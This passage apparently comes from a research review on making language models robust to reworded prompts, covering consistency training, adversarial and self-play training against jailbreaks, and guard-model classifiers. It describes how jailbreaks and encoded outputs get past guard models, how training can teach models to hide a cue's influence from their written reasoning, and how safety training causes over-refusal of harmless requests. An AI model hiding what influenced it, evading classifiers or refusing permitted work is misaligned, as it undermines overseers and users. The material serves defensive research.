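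| Model | Static: untrained | Static: BCT | Static: OPCT | Adaptive: untrained | Adaptive: BCT | Adaptive: OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 17% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 4% | 0% | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 0% | 0% |

The static test can't distinguish the two methods, because a difference of four points is only about four prompts. The adaptive test can on the Qwen models, but Han and colleagues report three incompatible figures for BCT. The table uses their detailed results, in which BCT stopped 90% of attacks on average. Their abstract gives 87%, and their main text gives an average attack success rate of 5%, which would mean that BCT stopped 95%. OPCT stopped about 99% or more in every version, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gap.

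The requests in these tests were new to the models, but the prepared jailbreaks were all role-plays and scenarios, like the training wrappers, and the attacker started from examples of the same kind. The results are therefore strong evidence that OPCT transfers to new requests, but weak evidence that it transfers to other ways of disguising a request.

The two methods also differed in how much ability the models lost. Each cell below gives the scores of the untrained model, the BCT model and the OPCT model, in that order.

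| Model | Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41 / 39 / 43 | 89 / 88 / 89 | 84 / 45 / 68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 / 17 / 38 | 81 / 57 / 59 | 84 / 77 / 76 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 63 / 4 / 58 | 91 / 7 / 88 | 74 / 10 / 62 |

BCT badly damaged gpt-oss-20b, which then scored 4% on the science questions. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the model was mostly failing to give an answer at all. Han and colleagues report that it refused far too often. Its reasoning may also have suffered. In their sycophancy experiment, training on faulty saved answers that contained no reasoning had led the same model to skip its reasoning, and the researchers had to remove those answers.

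BCT can probably be run without this collapse. For BCT, Han and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher than OPCT's and made nine passes over gpt-oss-20b's training data. Irpan and colleagues made one pass, and their BCT models lost much less ability. The comparison between BCT and OPCT therefore shows that one BCT setup was destructive, but not that training on saved answers caused all the damage.

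OPCT had drawbacks too. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points in science and 22 in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title. OPCT is also slower than BCT, because the student has to write new answers throughout training. Training all three models took about 16 hours with OPCT and about 20 minutes with BCT.

### Suggested answers and missing warnings

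In the sycophancy experiment, users suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Before training, the three models chose the suggested answer 15.4% of the time on average. Fine-tuning on saved answers reduced this to 11.2%, and OPCT reduced it to 8.1%. Without a suggestion, the models would have chosen that answer 5–6% of the time, so the suggestion added about 10 points before training, 5.5 after fine-tuning and 2.4 after OPCT.

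Invariance improved less. The answers to the clean and wrapped prompts differed in 17% of cases before training, 14% after fine-tuning and 11% after OPCT. In many of the remaining cases, the model must have switched to an answer the user hadn't suggested. The user's suggestion was wrong in every training and test example, unlike the random suggestions Chua and colleagues used, so a model that always rejected it would have scored well.

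A third experiment used OPCT to teach models to warn about hazards without a reminder. The teacher's prompt included a safety fact (for example, that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes), and the student's did not. The researchers trained on facts about medicine, older people, chemicals and cybersecurity, then tested on facts about animals, children and the outdoors. OPCT did better than fine-tuning on two of three models and equally well on the third.

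Han and colleagues checked for over-refusal with Safe-SAGE-Eval, a set of harmless questions on the same topics. Its score is the share of safety facts for which the model answers enough of the related harmless questions, averaged over nine definitions of "enough". After OPCT, Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b scored at least as well as before, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.89 to 0.81. The test counts only one-sentence refusals as failures, so it may miss some longer ones. The models tested were also the ones trained on safety facts, so the results don't show whether OPCT training against jailbreaks causes over-refusal.

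OPCT-trained models did not always learn the behavior described in the teacher's instructions. The teacher was instructed to help and not to refuse, but one trained model declined to give a recipe when a user asked for a toddler's snack with whole cherry tomatoes.

### Ignoring a cue or hiding its influence

Developers can read a model's written reasoning to check what influenced its answer, but consistency training could make this check less useful. The saved answers in BCT come from prompts without a cue, so they never mention one. A model can imitate them by ignoring the cue, but it can also follow the cue and leave it out of its reasoning. For example, it might blame a man's girlfriend because he does, then write a justification that mentions only her conduct.

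Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, call this second outcome obfuscation. OPCT could encourage it too, because a teacher whose prompt lacks the cue will assign a low probability to any mention of the cue. But in one of Han and colleagues' examples, the trained gpt-oss-20b still noted that the user wanted a defence of answer D, and rejected D anyway.

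To avoid rewarding silence, Imran and colleagues proposed rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), which rewards only the final decision. The model answers the clean prompt and the wrapped prompt many times each. Let T be 1 if an answer picks the option that the cue suggests and 0 otherwise. Let p be the average of T on the wrapped prompt and p_ref its average on the clean one. Each answer to the wrapped prompt then receives the reward

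r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p)

Suppose the model picks the suggested option in 40% of its answers with the cue and 5% without it. An answer that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and an answer that doesn't gets −0.35 × −0.4 = +0.14. The rewards shrink to zero as the two rates converge. If the model picks the suggested option less often with the cue than without it, the signs reverse, so RMCT also discourages contrarian answers. The formula doesn't include the model's reasoning, so the model can discuss the cue without a direct penalty.

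RMCT doesn't need a clean prompt either. A developer could train the model to move its rates for several versions towards their average. This would suit a quarrel told by different narrators, where no version is obviously the clean one. Imran and colleagues describe this option, but all their experiments used a clean prompt. Matching rates would also leave undecided cases unstable, as BCT does without a filter.

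### Does rate matching preserve honest reasoning?

Imran and colleagues compared RMCT with BCT on Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They trained with one cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested with that cue and five others on very hard exam questions. BCT trained on 2,048 pairs and 2,048 ordinary instructions. RMCT used only 64 questions, but sampled 128 answers to each of the two prompts per question, for a total of 16,384.

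BCT reduced the influence of the trained cue more than RMCT did. On the other five cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama. With gpt-oss-20b, only RMCT significantly reduced their average influence, mainly because BCT made the model more likely to defend a wrong answer the researchers had planted earlier in the conversation.

The researchers then looked at the cases in which adding the cue had switched the answer to the suggested option, and counted how often the response mentioned the cue. After BCT, both models mentioned the trained cue much less often, and the same was true of the other cues on average. A control model given the same kind of fine-tuning without cues showed no such drop. RMCT caused no significant drop for any of the five untrained cues, though gpt-oss-20b mentioned the trained cue less often.

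This measure can drop without obfuscation. The models got at most 18% of the clean questions right, so they were often guessing, and some answers would have switched by chance. Suppose the cue causes 20 switches, chance causes 10, and the model mentions the cue every time it causes a switch and never otherwise. The model then mentions the cue in 20 of 30 cases, or 67%. If training reduces the switches caused by the cue to 5 and nothing else changes, the figure falls to 5 of 15, or 33%.

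But chance switches can't easily explain the whole result. On Llama's untrained cues, BCT and RMCT reduced switching by similar amounts, but only BCT reduced mentions. On gpt-oss-20b, BCT reduced mentions without significantly reducing average switching. So BCT probably did teach some obfuscation. It is less clear how much of it a human reader would miss, because the researchers counted even indirect references to the cue as mentions.

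### Correct hints lose their influence too

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with BCT, ACT, attention matching and RMCT on the same data. They did not test OPCT. The training cue was a suggested answer placed before the question, and it was correct about a fifth of the time.

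All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often. RMCT transferred best to five other kinds of cue, but on Gemma much of its lead came from a new tendency to answer D, which the model chose on 54% of questions without a cue. A model that favours D seems to resist any suggestion of A, B or C.

The models also became less likely to follow correct suggestions. Gupta and colleagues took questions a model got wrong on its own and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. Training reduced the influence of both by nearly the same amount. This follows from the objective, since a model can match its clean-prompt behaviour perfectly by ignoring the suggestion. Whether this is a fault depends on the cue. A bare guess from a stranger is close to irrelevant, but a user who objects that the model has misread who owns the flat should be able to change its verdict. None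 of these experiments tested corrections of that kind.

The position of a suggestion also mattered. When wrong suggestions came at the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of their influence, and BCT made Llama follow them more than before. RMCT on Llama depended least on position. Varying the position in BCT's training data made BCT work at the end of the prompt too, but on Llama it became about half as effective at the start.

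This may be partly because training leaves the mechanism in place. A few attention heads carry suggestions to the answer. When Gupta and colleagues reset those heads to their values on the clean prompt, they corrected 60–91% of the errors that suggestions still caused after training. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

They also tried to make BCT selective. One version shifted the training answers towards the suggestion, as if it had a certain chance of being right, and another used the correct answers to decide when the model should follow it. Both preserved more of the influence of correct suggestions, but only by weakening the model's resistance to wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, with suggestions that are right half the time, as a more promising approach. That requires an answer key, which most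 forum disputes, unlike exam questions, don't have.

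## What does adversarial training on rephrasings add?

Paraphrase augmentation and consistency training use rewordings that a developer prepares before training starts. Adversarial training instead searches for rewordings that the current model fails on and trains the model on them. Nearly all the experiments below concern refusals. One measures the quality of ordinary answers, and none trains a model on moral verdicts.

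The aim is to

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over t in T(x) of L_θ(t(x), y) ]

Here T(x) is the set of allowed rewordings of a prompt x, y is the right verdict, and L_θ is the loss of a model with weights θ, for example the negative log-probability it assigns to y. The inner step finds the rewording with the highest loss, and the outer step changes the weights to reduce that loss. Paraphrase augmentation instead reduces the average loss over rewordings.

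Suppose a harmful request has ten wordings. Model A refuses nine of them 99% of the time and the tenth only 10% of the time, while model B refuses all ten 80% of the time. Their average losses are almost equal, at 0.24 and 0.22, but their worst losses are 2.30 and 0.22, so B scores much better on the min-max objective. B is the better choice against an attacker, who will look for the tenth wording. But a good-faith user who picks a wording at random gets the right verdict 90% of the time from A and only 80% from B.

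### Why text makes the search hard

Researchers first used adversarial training on image classifiers. A program can brighten a pixel slightly, calculate how the loss changes, and continue in the direction that increases it. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so the same calculation doesn't produce a new sentence. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains that researchers usually get around this by changing embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model.

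Searching over actual text is slow because the model has to process every candidate. R2D2, an early method of this kind from the HarmBench project, repeatedly optimised adversarial text during training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes it as strong but computationally demanding. Developers also can't use one list of difficult paraphrases for every model. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, cite earlier work showing that the worst paraphrases differ between models, and that measures such as the probability a model assigns to a text don't identify them.

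The search must also stay inside T(x), so each rephrasing has to keep the original meaning. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, drop this requirement for refusals. They count any prompt that produces harmful content as a failure, whatever request it came from. That works when the answer alone shows the error, but it would not work for a moral verdict, because whether "he was wrong" is an error depends on the story being judged.

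### The training loop and its judge

A full training loop has five steps:

1. A rewriter, usually a language model, produces new versions of a request.
2. The model in training answers them.
3. A judge, usually another language model, checks whether each version kept the meaning and whether the answer was harmful or needlessly refused a harmless request.
4. The failures enter the training data, and training makes better answers to those prompts more likely.
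5. Training also rewards the rewriter for the versions that caused failures, and the loop starts again.

The judge has to be more accurate than it would for ordinary augmentation, because a search for flipped verdicts favors rewrites in which the judge missed a changed fact. Suppose the judge misses a change to a relevant fact in 2% of rewritten quarrels, and these changes flip the verdict 80% of the time, while faithful rewordings flip it 5% of the time. Then about a quarter of the flips, 0.016/(0.016 + 0.049), come from changed facts. A training set made up of flips would have an error rate of about 25% instead of 2%, and training on it would teach the model to ignore facts that matter. A rewriter that learns from its successful flips could make this worse, since changing a fact is an easy way to change a verdict.

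Researchers check in different ways that a rephrasing keeps the original meaning. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), a judge rejects versions that change the meaning, and the rewriter earns no reward for them. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the rewriter earns a reward if its version falls in the same category as the original, harmful or harmless. This check is weaker because it would pass a rewrite that turned a request about burglary into one about poison.

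*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) rewards the model according to the original request's label, with no separate term for whether the rewrite keeps the request's meaning. Suppose that avoiding harm and refusing correctly are worth one point each. If the model refuses a rewritten harmful request, it gets 2 and the rewriter gets −2. If the rewriter instead makes the request harmless and the model answers it, the model gets one point for the safe answer and loses one for not refusing, so both get 0. The rewriter therefore does better by changing the meaning, and the model loses a point for a reasonable answer. A penalty on the rewriter for straying from its initial behaviour should limit this but doesn't remove the incentive.

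### Searching over text

Hu and colleagues start from harmful answers and look for prompts that might lead to them. Their rewriter is a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so it can write a prompt to fit a given answer. For each of 100 harmful requests, they generated 1,000 prompts, tried them all on the model they were going to train, and kept the 16 most effective. They had to generate 100,000 prompts and judge the answers to get 1,600 training examples. They ran this search once, before training, so the rewriter did not adapt to the model as it changed.

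They trained Llama 3 8B on these prompts with and without a second technique, which changes the prompts' embeddings. The first three result columns below give attack success rates on 100 harmful requests.

| Training | Diffusion rewordings | Random changes to the prompt | Any of five attacks | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% | 100% | 66% |
| Embedding changes only | 88% | 0% | 88% | 46% |
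| Reworded text only | 23% | 88% | 88% | 54% |
| Both | 32% | 0% | 36% | 46% |

Each technique left the model open to an attack that the other largely stopped. With both, at least one attack worked on 36% of requests, down from 100%. But the model also refused more than half of XSTest's safe prompts, up from about a third before training.

Finding effective prompts seems to matter more than training on many of them. Among versions of the combined method with similar refusal rates, 22% of the diffusion rewordings still succeeded after training on the 16 most effective prompts per request, compared with 61% after training on the 16 least effective and 54% after training on only the most effective one. This supports the main idea of adversarial training, but it isn't a clean comparison with ordinary paraphrases, because the quality of the generated text varied and some of the least effective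 prompts may have been garbled.

### Changing the model's internal numbers

Latent adversarial training changes embeddings or activations directly, which is faster than searching over words. Suppose a model refuses when a score w·h is positive, where h = (1, 1) represents the prompt and w = (3, 4) gives the weights, so the score is 7. If an adversary can add any vector δ of length at most ε to h, the most damaging δ points directly against w. Since w has length 5, this lowers the score by 5ε. With ε = 1 the score is 2 and the model still refuses, but with ε = 1.5 it is −0.5 and the model complies. A real network needs several gradient steps instead of one formula, but this still avoids trying thousands of sentences. All the training runs in the 2024 paper that describes R2D2 as computationally demanding took less than 12 hours.

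The faster method gives less control over meaning. The changed numbers may not correspond to any sentence, and limiting the size of the change doesn't guarantee that they still represent the same request.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that earlier methods also cover few kinds of failure in training, because they look for one change at a time, often one that makes the model produce a fixed harmful answer. Their method learns many vectors together. It adds each vector v_k to the activations at an early layer and records c_k, the average shift at a later layer over a batch of harmful prompts. It then chooses the vectors to maximise the nuclear norm of the matrix C = [c₁, …, c_K], which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Two shifts of length 3 in the same direction have a nuclear norm of 3√2, or about 4.2, while two at right angles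 have a nuclear norm of 6. The objective therefore favours shifts that are large and point in different directions.

The outer step trains the model to refuse harmful prompts whichever vector is present, and to answer harmless prompts as the original model did. Chen and colleagues compared the method with four earlier ones on three open models. The two middle columns give harmfulness scores, from 0 to 100, for answers to reworded requests. The last column gives the share of harmless prompts refused on OR-Bench, a test for over-refusal. Each cell lists the result for the untrained model, the range for the earlier methods, and the result for the new method.

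| Model | Requests in other languages | Requests in the style of code | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.8 / 5.6–6.4 / 3.7 | 23.3 / 18.9–20.2 / 6.3 | 5.6% / 15.4–21.5% / 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0 / 4.1–4.6 / 3.5 | 22.3 / 18.7–19.2 / 8.3 | 10.0% / 27.4–38.4% / 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.5 / 9.9–11.3 / 6.2 | 25.9 / 21.4–22.8 / 8.9 | 1.2% / 3.3–4.7% / 4.2% |

The earlier methods carried over fairly well to other languages but hardly at all to code. The new method did much better on code, but refusals of harmless prompts still roughly doubled on Qwen and Llama and more than tripled on Mistral. The true increases may be larger, because the training data included 1,000 other harmless prompts from OR-Bench.

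Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety of the vectors. In a further experiment on Qwen, training with the 64 most dissimilar vectors worked as well as training with all 512, and both worked better than training with one. But the experiment didn't include 64 similar vectors, so it's unclear how much of the gain over a single vector came from variety and how much from the number of vectors.

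Over-refusal can be far worse than in this table. When Liu and colleagues tested the latent method from the 2024 paper on Llama 3.1 8B, the model went from answering 92.4% of safe XSTest prompts to answering 0.4%. Qwen2.5-7B went from 94.8% to 55.2%.

### A latent version of ordinary paraphrase

Fu and Barez applied the idea to good-faith rewording. They gave Llama-2-13b-chat 100 queries, each with ten checked paraphrases. In the model's activations, the paraphrase that got the worst answer tended to be further from the original query than paraphrases usually are from each other. This distance correlated only loosely with the drop in answer quality, at 0.36.

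The method's inner step therefore looks for the largest change δ to the activations that keeps the loss on the reference answer within ε of its original value. This limit is a proxy for preserving the meaning. The method thus trains on large changes that have little effect on the loss, although the min-max objective requires changes that maximise it.

The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained models' answers over GPT-4's answer to the original query. The first figure in each cell is the average over paraphrases, and the second uses only the worst paraphrase of each query.

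| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.4% / 1.4% | 12.6% / 0.0% |
| Added paraphrases | 13.8% / 1.8% | 12.4% / 1.6% |
| Consistency between paraphrases | 11.6% / 3.1% | 10.5% / 1.0% |
| Latent paraphrases | 15.5% / 2.0% | 14.1% / 1.6% |

Latent paraphrases gave the best average on both models, but in the worst case they did no better than the simpler methods, and the differences there were too small to rank the methods reliably. In another experiment in the paper, Llama 3 8B trained with latent paraphrases scored 5.0% on the worst paraphrases instead of 2.0%. This is the only experiment here on ordinary paraphrases, and it measures how good the answers are, not whether the model reaches the same harm verdict.

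### Training the rewriter and the model together

A rewriter trained against a model that never changes tends to repeat itself. When Liu and colleagues tried this, 86% of the rewriter's attacks ended up using a single tactic. They therefore had one model play both rewriter and defender. It rewrites a request, then answers the rewritten version, and in each role it first writes reasoning that the other role can't see. The defender is rewarded for avoiding harm and for refusing only harmful prompts, and the rewriter gets the opposite reward. The rewriter also tries to make harmless requests look suspicious, so that the defender can't win every round by refusing.

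Liu and colleagues support this with an argument from game theory. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. If harmful answers score below zero and a plain refusal scores zero, the defender's expected reward at equilibrium is at least zero, because it can always refuse. If some prompt still led to a harmful answer, the rewriter could switch to that prompt and push the reward below zero, which would contradict the equilibrium. A defender at equilibrium is therefore safe on every prompt, according to the judge. The result describes an ideal end point that actual training doesn't reach, and it doesn't by itself rule out a model that refuses everything.

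Wen and colleagues object to using one model as both attacker and defender because the two roles produce opposing updates to the same weights. Paulus and colleagues add that a model able to write attacks on request is unsafe as a defender. Both teams therefore use separate models. Wen and colleagues update them in turn, while Paulus and colleagues train them at the same time.

Paulus and colleagues also object to giving the rewriter the exact opposite of the defender's reward, because the rewriter could then win by making the defender produce gibberish. Their rewriter instead wins if the defender answers a harmful request or declines a harmless one. Their judge scores the defender by picking the better of two answers to the same prompt, rather than giving each a mark.

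Both teams that used simultaneous training took plain prompts from WildJailbreak and tested on that dataset's disguised prompts. Each cell shows the figures before and after training.

| Study and model | Disguised harmful prompts, attack success | Disguised harmless prompts answered | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% / 48.9% | 99.2% / 97.9% | 94.8% / 96.0% |
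| Liu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% / 21.4% | 98.4% / 93.6% | 92.4% / 94.9% |
| Paulus and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% / 8.5% | 100% / 94.4% | 82.4% / 81.2% |
| Paulus and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% / 6.4% | 98.8% / 69.9% | 84.4% / 88.0% |

The two studies used different judges, so their rows are not strictly comparable, but separate models seem to have stopped more attacks. Paulus and colleagues describe the loss of compliance as slight, but their Llama model refused 30% of the disguised harmless prompts. The XSTest results do not show this over-refusal, and neither did those in the WildJailbreak experiments.

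Llama seems prone to refusing disguised harmless prompts. When Paulus and colleagues trained it with Liu and colleagues' published code, it answered 72.8% of these prompts, far below the 93.6% that Liu and colleagues report. Without private reasoning, Liu and colleagues' own version answered only 52.8%.

Self-play need not take much longer than training on a fixed set of attacks. When Liu and colleagues included some supervised fine-tuning to preserve conversational quality, training Llama took 3 hours 32 minutes with self-play and 3 hours 35 minutes with fixed attacks. Without the fine-tuning, self-play took 44–48% longer. Paulus and colleagues allowed each run up to 48 hours on 16 H200 processors, or 768 processor-hours.

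Two studies test how much of the improvement comes from the rewriter's ability to adapt. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B and reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts from 74.2% to 50.5% with a fixed set of attacks, and to 37.2% with self-play. Paulus and colleagues made a closer comparison on Qwen2.5-7B by leaving out only the rewriter's training in how to cause failures.

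| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN (a set of jailbreak prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Rewriter does not adapt | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge marks answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |

An adaptive rewriter roughly halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. How the judge compared answers mattered more on all three tests. A developer with a limited budget might therefore do better to improve the judge before training the rewriter.

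### Does wider coverage help with new rewordings?

Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training fails on simple rewordings, such as past-tense or translated requests, because its training prompts cover too little of natural language. They also prove that the average worst-case loss on a generator's prompts differs from the average on real prompts by at most 2Mε, where M is an upper bound on the size of the loss and ε is the average total variation distance between the generator's prompts and real ones that lead to the same harmful answers. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of prompts.

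The bound is useful only if ε is small, and no one knows the real distribution well enough to check. It also applies only to an average over prompts, and an attacker can choose a prompt so rare that it hardly affects that average.

The experiments give mixed support. Training on 16 diffusion prompts per request instead of one made new diffusion rewordings less successful, but the same generator produced the training and test prompts. The other four attacks are a better test because the generator was not used in them.

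| Attack success on the other four attacks | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding changes only | 4%, 13%, 0%, 0% | 9%, 14%, 11%, 0% |
| Embedding changes and diffusion prompts | 8%, 8%, 0%, 2% | 5%, 0%, 2%, 1% |

On Llama, adding the diffusion prompts made no clear difference. On Qwen, it made three of the four attacks less successful, but the share of safe XSTest prompts answered also fell from 54% to 46%, so part of the improvement may come from the model refusing more often in general. Chen and colleagues also tested Hu and colleagues' method, along with three other earlier methods. Although its training used a wide variety of prompts, it lowered the harmfulness score for code-style requests on Qwen2.5-7B only from 23.3 to 19.4.

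Chen and colleagues' method reduced that score to 6.3 without any code-style prompts in its training data. Some of the vectors it learned made the model produce code-like answers, so the search had found that kind of failure by itself. Wide coverage seems to help when it includes the relevant kind of failure, which a large number of prompts doesn't guarantee.

Tests with fixed prompts have overstated how well models withstand adaptive attackers, as the OPCT experiments with a trained attacker also showed for BCT. Paulus and colleagues' Qwen model gave harmful answers to 4.7% of HarmBench's prepared jailbreaks, but three adaptive attacks on the same benchmark succeeded 7.2%, 10.0% and 25.3% of the time. The last attack uses unreadable text, which the team had deliberately left out of training. Liu and colleagues' self-play reduced the success rate of an attacker that could plan over several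 turns only from 88% to 80% on Qwen2.5-7B.

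## Can separate input and output classifiers supply the stability instead?

The methods described so far change the model that writes the answers. A developer can instead leave that model unchanged and add safety classifiers, also called guard models, which are separate models that label a prompt or an answer as harmful or harmless. The experiments below measure what these classifiers block but don't measure moral verdicts.

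In the usual arrangement, an input classifier reads the prompt and gives it a harm score. If the score is above a threshold, the system refuses. Otherwise the main model starts to answer, and an output classifier updates its own score with each new token. If that score crosses its threshold, the system stops the answer, even mid-sentence. The user gets a full answer only if the main model gives one and both scores stay below their thresholds.

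Classifiers can only add refusals. They can help when a rewording turns the main model's refusal into a harmful answer, but they can't restore the answer when a rewording makes the model refuse to explain how to get into one's own flat.

### Judging the answer instead of the prompt

If an output classifier doesn't see the prompt, the prompt's wording can affect it only through the answer. A role-play or a change of tense may get the main model to explain how to make a poison, but the explanation still has to include the ingredients and steps.

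In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that separate classifiers can supply this stability. They tested classifiers on jailbreaks that used kinds of rewording absent from the training data, and the output classifiers did better on these than on the familiar kinds. They suggest two reasons. Only the prompts were reworded in new ways, so the answers still resembled the training answers. The new jailbreaks also tended to damage the main model's answers, which may have made them look more suspicious. The second reason wouldn't apply to a jailbreak that doesn't damage the answer.

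An output classifier still depends on the wording of the answer, which an attacker can influence by asking the main model to write in code or to replace sensitive names with innocent ones. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts, reasoning and answers. When attackers had encoded the original prompts, two of the leading guard models had F1 scores of only 35% and 30% on the final answers. F1 combines the share of harmful answers that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

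Ordinary wording can mislead an output classifier too. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) report that a guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, where 1 is safe. It gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", only 0.41, below the usual threshold of 0.5. The word "unsafe" probably lowered the second score, so this resembles the lexical overfitting that Röttger and colleagues found in models' refusals.

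### How paraphrases move the scores

Pinneri and Louizos measured this problem in six open guard models: two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. They took answers to prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, and had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, paraphrase each answer and then remove paraphrases it judged to have a different meaning. An answer counts as flipped if at least one paraphrase scores on the other side of the 0.5 threshold, so this is a worst-case measure.

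Before any training, 59–80% of the answers that a guard model rated unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. Only 0.5–4.3% of the answers it rated safe had a paraphrase that it rated unsafe. A person rewording a harmful answer would therefore often find a version that gets past the guard model.

Some of these flips may be correct, because Qwen's check that the paraphrases kept the same meaning was weak. On a standard set of sentence pairs rated by people, only 64% of the pairs Qwen accepted were close in meaning. A much stricter setting raised this to 92%, but Qwen then accepted only 6.5% of the true matches. The error rate was probably lower in the study, since a deliberate paraphrase is more likely to be faithful than a pair from a test set. Still, one of the paper's examples pairs "Don't let anyone in" (0.21) with "Prevent any unauthorized access" (0.90). The second sentence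 lets authorised people in, so it describes a different and more ordinary rule.

### Choosing a shared target

To reduce the flips, Pinneri and Louizos used a form of consistency training. For each set of n paraphrases with scores p₁ to pₙ, they compute a single target p̂ and train the guard model to minimise

(1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

There is no clean version whose score could serve as the target, so p̂ has to come from the scores themselves. The simplest choices are the mean and the median. The paper proposes a third, which it calls skew-aware:

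1. Convert each score to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
2. Use the quartiles to measure whether the scores have a long tail on one side.
3. If a few scores are unusually high, use the 25th percentile as the target. If a few are unusually low, use the 75th. If the scores are roughly symmetric, use the 40th.

Suppose a model gives five paraphrases safety scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.53, so a model trained towards the mean would rate all five safe, although it had rated three of them unsafe. The two high scores form a tail, so the skew-aware target is 0.30, and a model trained towards it would rate all five unsafe.

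The rule is less cautious when the tail is at the low end. With scores of 0.05, 0.20, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, the target is 0.70. If the answer is harmful and only two wordings revealed the harm, training teaches the model to miss it in all five.

In the experiments, training towards the mean often produced the fewest flips, but it pushed scores upwards, and some models no longer rated any answer confidently unsafe. Accuracy also fell slightly. Only the skew-aware target raised average accuracy for both the larger and the smaller models.

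### Stability, accuracy and calibration

Each cell in the table below gives figures before and after skew-aware training. The accuracy figures are for BeaverTails, a set of answers that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

| Guard model | Answers rated unsafe that flipped | Answers rated safe that flipped | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% / 36.8% | 1.3% / 2.9% | 68.7% / 72.0% | 0.283 / 0.185 |
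| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% / 50.0% | 0.5% / 1.6% | 72.5% / 74.5% | 0.256 / 0.183 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% / 46.8% | 4.3% / 3.6% | 79.9% / 79.8% | 0.047 / 0.089 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% / 65.4% | 1.5% / 2.3% | 80.8% / 82.9% | 0.087 / 0.127 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% / 33.8% | 0.8% / 3.6% | 48.0% / 49.1% | 0.483 / 0.423 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% / 35.7% | 1.1% / 1.8% | 47.7% / 49.1% | 0.483 / 0.444 |

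The paper's headline result is larger than these figures suggest. The paper reports that training cut the average flip rate by about 58%, from 36.1% to 14.9%. This average gives equal weight to three bands of answers (confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe), regardless of how many answers each band held.

This average can fall without any change in the verdicts, as one of the paper's own experiments shows. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds value by a constant, so no score crosses 0.5 and no label changes. With a constant of 5, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.39, which moves the answer from the confidently unsafe band to the ambiguous one. Temperature scaling alone reduced the average from 36.1% to 21.1%.

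The figures in the table don't have this problem, because they divide answers only at the threshold. On average, the flip rate fell from 68% to 45% among answers first rated unsafe and rose from 1.6% to 2.6% among answers first rated safe. Most answers in ordinary use are harmless, so the small increase can outweigh the larger reduction. On these averages, training increases the total number of flips if more than about 96% of answers are first rated safe.

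The results were also mixed for four styles absent from training: Shakespearean, legal, overly dramatic and pirate speech. Flips among confidently unsafe answers fell in all six models, but flips among confidently safe answers rose in three, including the larger Granite model, where they went from 18.9% to 26.9%.

Accuracy improved in five of the six models. The paper's average gain was about 2.5% relative to the starting accuracy, or roughly 1.6 percentage points. The largest reduction in flips, 81%, was for ShieldGemma 2B, which labelled only 49% of the test answers correctly after training, about as good as guessing between two labels.

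Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in a group of verdicts and 70% of them are right, the gap is 0.20. The calibration error is the average gap over groups of verdicts with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Training reduced this error by up to about 35% in the Llama Guard models and by less in ShieldGemma. The error rose by 46% and 90% in the Granite models, which were well calibrated before training.

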